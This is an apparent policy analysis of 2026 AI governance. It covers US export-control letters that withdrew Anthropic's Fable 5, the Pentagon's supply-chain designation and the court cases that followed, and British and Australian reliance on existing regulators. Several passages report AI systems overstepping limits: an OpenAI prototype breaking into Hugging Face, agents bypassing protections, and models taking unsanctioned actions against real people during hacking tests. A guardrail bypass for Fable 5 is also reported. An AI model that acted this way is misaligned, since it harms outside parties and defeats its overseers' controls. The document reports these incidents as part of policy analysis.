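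In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter in late June. Commerce had in effect reversed its position for one company without withdrawing the opinions. A judge applying *Skidmore* would probably give little weight to a new interpretation that contradicts three earlier ones without explanation.

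Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 but which had not become law by the time of the letter. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this authority. The bill is reasonable but inconclusive evidence of a gap, because legislators sometimes propose a bill just to settle a doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in the 2018 Act.

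### The best legal case for Commerce

The government's most promising argument is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a user abroad gets Fable 5 to write working instructions for such an attack, the answer might meet that definition, and it has plainly left the country. On this theory, Commerce doesn't have to show that access to the model is a release, because the company releases each answer to the user.

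The same theory doesn't restrict a user who asks for a pasta recipe. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so only blocking everything was safe. The two sides' factual dispute was over whether the filters were that weak. Another problem, according to the Harvard essay, is that the letter restricted the models by name and didn't mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone develop.

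Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. If enough answers let a competitor copy much of what a model can do, selling access starts to resemble selling the technology. But the comparison with object code counts against this argument, because giving someone object code isn't a deemed export merely because laborious copying is possible.

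An export control on the weights would have a stronger legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the guardrails.

The output theory is enough to make the letter defensible, but it better supports a narrower order. Commerce could have required a license only for access that bypassed specified safeguards. As Mayer Brown suggests, it could also have published a temporary classification for models with certain abilities, so that every developer would have known the threshold.

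### Getting a judge to decide

Congress made these questions hard to litigate. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts Commerce's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce therefore doesn't have to take comments before it imposes a control, and a company can't use the APA to argue that a control is arbitrary or exceeds the statute. *Loper Bright* may also carry less weight here, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's instructions to reviewing courts.

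A company can still bring constitutional claims, for example that the government restricted its speech or punished it without due process. It can also ask a court to stop an official who is acting entirely outside the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), however, the Supreme Court said such a claim is available only when an agency acts entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. It is hard to find anything in the Export Control Reform Act that specifically forbids treating remote access as an export.

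Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer's lawyers suggest that other companies may also get faster and better results that way. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the models were unavailable.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue, filing a complaint on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. According to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

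Legion argues that no statute supports the directive. It says a model's answers are "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects, but Commerce did not rely on that act in the letter. Legion also invokes the major questions doctrine and the February ruling against President Trump's tariffs. Several Justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, but Legion could answer that switching off a product for Americans is a domestic matter.

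The court appears not to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* by early December. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply is that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the legal theory behind the June letter will remain untested, and Commerce could use it again in another letter.

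### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The export letter arrived during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the government over military contracts. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but Anthropic refused.

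On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

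Hegseth used two procurement statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement statute, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the second, made under 41 U.S.C. 4713, in the D.C. Circuit. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its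 technology.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk the 2018 act covers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during an active conflict.

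On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The full court had not ruled when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch.

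Both rulings can stand for now because they concern separate designations under separate statutes. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more relevant to Legion because Legion's case is in a trial court that has to follow D.C. Circuit precedent. If judges accept the Pentagon's view of a security risk this readily, they may accept Commerce's as readily.

The designation did nothing to make frontier models safer. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much. Three months later, Commerce acted because it thought the company had not restricted one of them enough. Existing statutes let officials pressure Anthropic in both directions, which is one reason critics want Congress to specify when the government may block a model.

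### The 2026 actions and the six oversight tasks

The table compares the government's three main instruments across the six oversight tasks. The entries for the framework rely on the June order and on how officials handled GPT-5.6, because the framework is secret.

| Task | June export letters | Voluntary framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn who is training what | No | Only models that developers choose to share | No reports to government |
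| Test before release | No, Fable 5 was already on sale | Up to 30 days of access | Outside auditors check each company's controls |
| Set requirements | None published | None published | Broad principles |
| Block or withdraw | Yes, within hours | By request | No |
| Receive incident reports | No | No known duty | To the company's board |
| Penalise breaches | Yes, for unlicensed exports | No formal penalty | No |

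The export-control letters succeeded most clearly at blocking access to a model. No rulemaking or FTC lawsuit could have taken a model away from the public on a Friday evening. The letters also carried a serious threat, because a wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Export law would give Commerce much less power over a model whose weights anyone can download, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already published widely. Commerce would also have trouble using export law against a model offered only to Americans, if the developer could verify who they were. The June letter stopped Fable 5 from being used within the United States only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish domestic users from foreign ones quickly enough.

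The penalties likewise apply only to providing a model without a license, not to training it carelessly or hiding an accident. Nothing in the table would have required OpenAI to tell the government about the prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Whether the risk justified the shutdown

Supporters of the June letter think the government faced an emergency and used the law available. Sacks said the technique for bypassing Fable 5's guardrails made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he is right, waiting for a legislative rule or even a carefully written public notice would have been reckless. Kessler told the House committee that the decision reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk, not a phone call from Amazon.

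Anthropic says that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody, because an attacker could use a different model.

Outsiders can't judge how grave the original danger was, because Commerce has published neither its evaluation nor the letter. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stronger guardrails, which make it fall back on weaker models more often. That shows the company could make changes the government wanted, but not that the danger was grave. The Hugging Face intrusion in July supports the general worry about models that can hack, though the models involved came from OpenAI, whose earlier products Commerce had not acted against.

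Some strong critics accept that the government might need to act this way. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair statutory process based on technical facts. The main complaint is the lack of known standards. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that this makes the arrangement worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, which he also opposes. The FDA must give reasons tied to specific risks, and a company can appeal. Nobody outside the talks knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous in June or safe enough 18 days later.

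Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. An official could delay one company's model and approve its competitor's, and customers and courts would have no published test against which to check the decisions. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. His reaction gives people reason to suspect that Commerce acted from hostility, though it doesn't prove it.

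Rasser would fix the problem with a new statute. He proposes an independent agency that could validate a security claim within 72 hours and then choose a remedy proportionate to the danger. A narrow flaw might need only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat could justify an emergency order that lapses unless the agency issues written findings within 30 days. He would build the agency on Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations but had only about 30 staff in July.

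Commerce could do part of this without Congress. Just Security recommends public guidance on what threat the Anthropic letter addressed, what a company must do to remove that threat and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness. The guidance would also limit the department's freedom to treat each company differently. In July, a Republican congressman asked whether BIS should spend more effort on policy and less on enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

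## Britain and Australia: relying on existing regulators

Britain and Australia have also tried to govern AI mainly through existing laws and regulators, but their courts work differently from American ones. American courts may require clear authorization from Congress for a large new power, and they can let a company sue over a document years after an agency published it. These rules account for some of the limits on American guidance. If the same oversight tasks go undone in Britain and Australia, the courts are probably not the main reason they go undone in the United States.

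### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It proposed no AI statute or AI regulator, and the principles had no legal force. The government expected to add a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, but never did.

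This approach suits companies that use AI in an already regulated business. The Financial Conduct Authority can ask a bank whether its lending model treats customers fairly, because it already supervises the bank. No regulator supervises the training of general-purpose models in that way. In February 2024 the British government accepted that such models might escape regulators that each cover one field, and that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks better.

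### How British judges treat guidance

British judges never had a rule like *Chevron*, which *Loper Bright* ended in the United States. They decide for themselves what a statute means, sometimes before anyone has enforced the guidance.

In *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981), the courts had to apply an old statute to a new technique. The Abortion Act 1967 protected abortions carried out by a "registered medical practitioner". Hospitals later adopted a method in which a doctor started the procedure and nurses did much of the rest over many hours. The health department advised that this was legal as long as a doctor stayed in charge. The nurses' college feared that its members could face prosecution and asked the courts to declare the advice wrong. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the advice by three votes to two, based on its own reading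 of the act.

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to challenge guidance directly. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), a man with convictions for sexual offences challenged guidance on when the police should disclose such records to the public. The court held that guidance is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct by the people it addresses, but not just because it leaves something out. Claimants must also sue promptly, normally within three months, after which a British regulator's guidance is fairly safe from direct challenge. A company can still dispute the regulator's reading of the law if the regulator later takes action against it.

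British courts also leave regulators some discretion when Parliament has used vague words. In a 1993 case about bus companies around Sheffield, the competition authority could investigate only mergers affecting "a substantial part of the United Kingdom", and the area held roughly 3% of the population. The House of Lords decided what "substantial" meant in law, then let the authority judge whether the area qualified. American agencies have similar discretion when Congress uses a flexible term. But Britain has no major questions doctrine, so a regulator applying an old power to AI would face one fewer legal objection.

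### Statutory codes

Parliament sometimes tells a regulator to write a code of practice and specifies what effect the code will have. Such a code has more force than ordinary guidance but less than a legislative rule.

In the ladder example, suppose the statute told the agency to write a code, and the code recommended testing every ladder with a 300-pound load. Skipping the test would not itself break the law. But if a customer fell and sued the shop that skipped it, the judge would have to consider the code when deciding whether the ladder was unreasonably dangerous, whereas a judge may ignore ordinary guidance.

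The Data Protection Act 2018 requires courts and the data regulator to consider any relevant part of a code of practice. Before a code is issued, a minister must lay it before Parliament, and either chamber can block it within 40 days. This makes a code slower to issue than guidance and harder for the next government to remove quickly.

Judges may expect public bodies to follow a code closely. In *Munjaz* (2005), a high-security psychiatric hospital had doctors check on secluded patients less often than the statutory mental health code recommended. The House of Lords held that the hospital needed cogent reasons to depart from the code, and ruled three to two that it had them.

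Codes also seem to influence technology companies. Britain's code on children's data took full effect in September 2021. That summer YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, and Instagram made new accounts for younger teenagers private by default. The companies were also under pressure from American politicians at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the code alone.

The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the data regulator expected to produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions in 2026. Such a code can help a judge apply data protection law to a model, but it can't add a duty to test the model for hacking ability, because the underlying act is about personal data.

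### What the data regulator won from ten developers

The Information Commission, Britain's data regulator, has probably had more practical effect on frontier developers than any other British regulator. Most people still call it the ICO, after its old name, the Information Commissioner's Office.

In 2025 the ICO began supervising 11 developers, chosen for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to explain more clearly how they use people's data, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and check their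 safeguards more rigorously. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh developer, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. That investigation is still under way.

The list is impressive because it includes a Chinese developer and most of the leading American ones. But it includes both changes already made and promises of future ones, and the ICO is still checking whether the companies keep those promises.

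The episode also doesn't show what guidance can do on its own. *Mind the gap*, by the lawyer Jameson, explains that the ICO published expectations for generative AI developers on the same day, covering subjects such as transparency and people's rights over their data. But the ICO had already spent two years dealing with these companies directly, and it counted halted data processing among the results of its earlier work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta (ICO, 2026). It can also order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with £20 billion in revenue could be fined up to £800 million for a first breach, for which the FTC usually couldn't impose a fine at all. The episode supports the weaker claim that guidance works when the regulator has strong powers to back it up.

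The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law. For example, people can ask a company to erase their personal data in some circumstances. A company can delete a row from a customer database, but a model trained on billions of web pages has no such row, although it may still be able to repeat what a page said about somebody. The ICO's report also took a position on whether a model can itself contain personal data. If it can, anyone holding such a model might have duties under the act.

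Guidance can't resolve this conflict if the law does require something developers can't do. The ICO is raising the problem with ministers, and Stan reports that the ICO thinks a solution will need industry, regulators and government to work together. Similarly, Congress had to change the statute before the FDA could let companies retrain medical software without applying again.

### Agents that cross several regulators' fields

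The ICO has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI) about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections or reached external systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents.

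In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI then changed its testing procedures. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can investigate such an incident if it involves personal data, but an agent that shut down a factory without involving personal data would be outside its remit.

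On 30 October the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or sending messages for their users. The four regulators coordinate such work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) states that the forum is not a legal entity. A joint statement therefore has only the force that each regulator's own powers give it.

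Coordination is still useful. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service, which could concern all four regulators. They can use a joint statement to explain what each of them expects, so that the developer doesn't get contradictory answers. But their combined remits don't include the power to inspect a model before release.

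### The frontier bill that never came

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to go further than the white paper. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models, according to UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024). It did not promise a bill, and no government bill on frontier AI followed. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026) found AI legislation "conspicuously absent" from the May 2026 King's Speech. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government had instead put AI measures into bills on other subjects.

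Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has argued that existing law already does a lot to regulate AI. In autumn 2026 he said copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he wouldn't do "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) put the copyright claim to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

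British copyright law does little about models that companies train abroad, because it covers only training in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but abandoned that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Parliament's human rights committee asked for comprehensive AI legislation in September, and the government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that month that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Burnham hopes the G20 will agree to a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. The compact would have developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how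 they manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). For now, the government is asking companies to do both voluntarily.

### New powers in a cybersecurity bill

Ministers have nevertheless sought some binding powers over AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting hospitals, power, water and other essential services. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

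On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would consider using the bill to address AI systems that escape human control and to collect reports of near misses. A week later ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

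In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that a new government clause could let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. Whether the clause covered a developer would depend on who used its model. If an electricity company relied on the model, the developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. A developer with no such customers would presumably stay outside the clause, however dangerous its model.

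Smith objects that the clause appeared so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. The objection is fair, but the timing also shows how quickly a British government with a majority can ask for a new power. An American agency in the same position would have to hope that an old statute already granted it. At the end of November the bill still had not passed.

### Australia drops its guardrails

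Australia proposed binding duties for AI developers, then abandoned them. In September 2024 the government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test models before release, monitor them afterwards, keep records and show that they complied. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the plan until officials had checked what existing law could do.

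Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 followed much of that advice. It relied on existing laws, most of which don't mention any particular technology, and on the regulators that already enforce them. It also provided A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise ministers on gaps in the law, but the institute can't require a developer to hand over a model.

The Australian government gave up the guardrails before any court could consider them, so the courts didn't force this choice. Regulators there were already used to judges interpreting statutes for themselves, because the High Court had declined to adopt *Chevron* deference in *Enfield* (2000), a case about a planning decision.

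Australia's existing laws already apply to some AI companies. In October 2025 the consumer regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by not telling them about a cheaper plan without its AI assistant. That month the online safety regulator, eSafety, sent notices to four AI companion services, including Character.AI, asking how they protected users. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that companies can face civil penalties if they don't comply, so they can't decline to answer as they could with a voluntary request.

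Australia also has industry codes with more force than Britain's data protection codes. eSafety can direct a company to comply with a registered code and seek a penalty if the company ignores the direction. Codes covering companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. They are meant to keep harmful material away from children, so they wouldn't help much with a model that hacks.

Breese recounts that by October 2026, reports were growing that agents built by American labs had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. If an agent exposed an Australian body's records, that body might have to report a data breach. But this duty falls on the victim, and it doesn't give the government a right to inspect the lab's next model.

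### The two countries and the six oversight tasks

The table covers powers in force in early December 2026, so it leaves out the British cybersecurity bill.

| Task | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who is training what | Mostly voluntary; the ICO can ask about personal data | Mostly voluntary; eSafety can question online services |
| Test before release | By AISI, if the developer agrees | By the safety institute, if the developer agrees |
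| Set requirements | For data protection and regulated sectors | For online safety and regulated sectors |
| Block or withdraw | Can stop unlawful use of personal data | No general power over models |
| Receive incident reports | Data breaches and attacks on essential services | Data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Penalise breaches | Large fines, mainly under data protection law | Large fines, mainly under consumer and online safety law |

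These gaps look much like the American ones, although court defeats did not cause them. Neither country's legislature has given a regulator the job of overseeing frontier development, so there is no general duty for guidance to interpret. American courts add further obstacles, but removing those obstacles would not create such a duty in the United States.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to a similar view of Britain in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It listed ten gaps, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt deployment. The committee also wanted stronger controls on models that developers use internally, which would matter for prototypes like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

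AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and does the best frontier testing in either country, but it isn't a regulator and depends on goodwill for access to models. In January, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to tell Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release. In October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said the government had worked with the labs and Washington for weeks "to retain access" to unreleased models. By then, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right of access wouldn't need to spend weeks securing it, at least from companies that wanted to stay in the British market.

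### Asking for powers without losing the models

The British government has asked for some new powers, and the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." Peers have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

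Reynolds fears that developers would respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, and most other frontier developers are American or Chinese. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

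There is a little evidence on how much access a country might lose. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, which has a dedicated AI statute. If the statute explained the whole difference, it would have affected about 4% of releases, some of them only delayed. But developers have more reason to accept demanding rules in the EU, whose market is several times larger than Britain's. Australia's market is smaller still, so both countries would find it easier to impose a testing duty if larger markets did so too.
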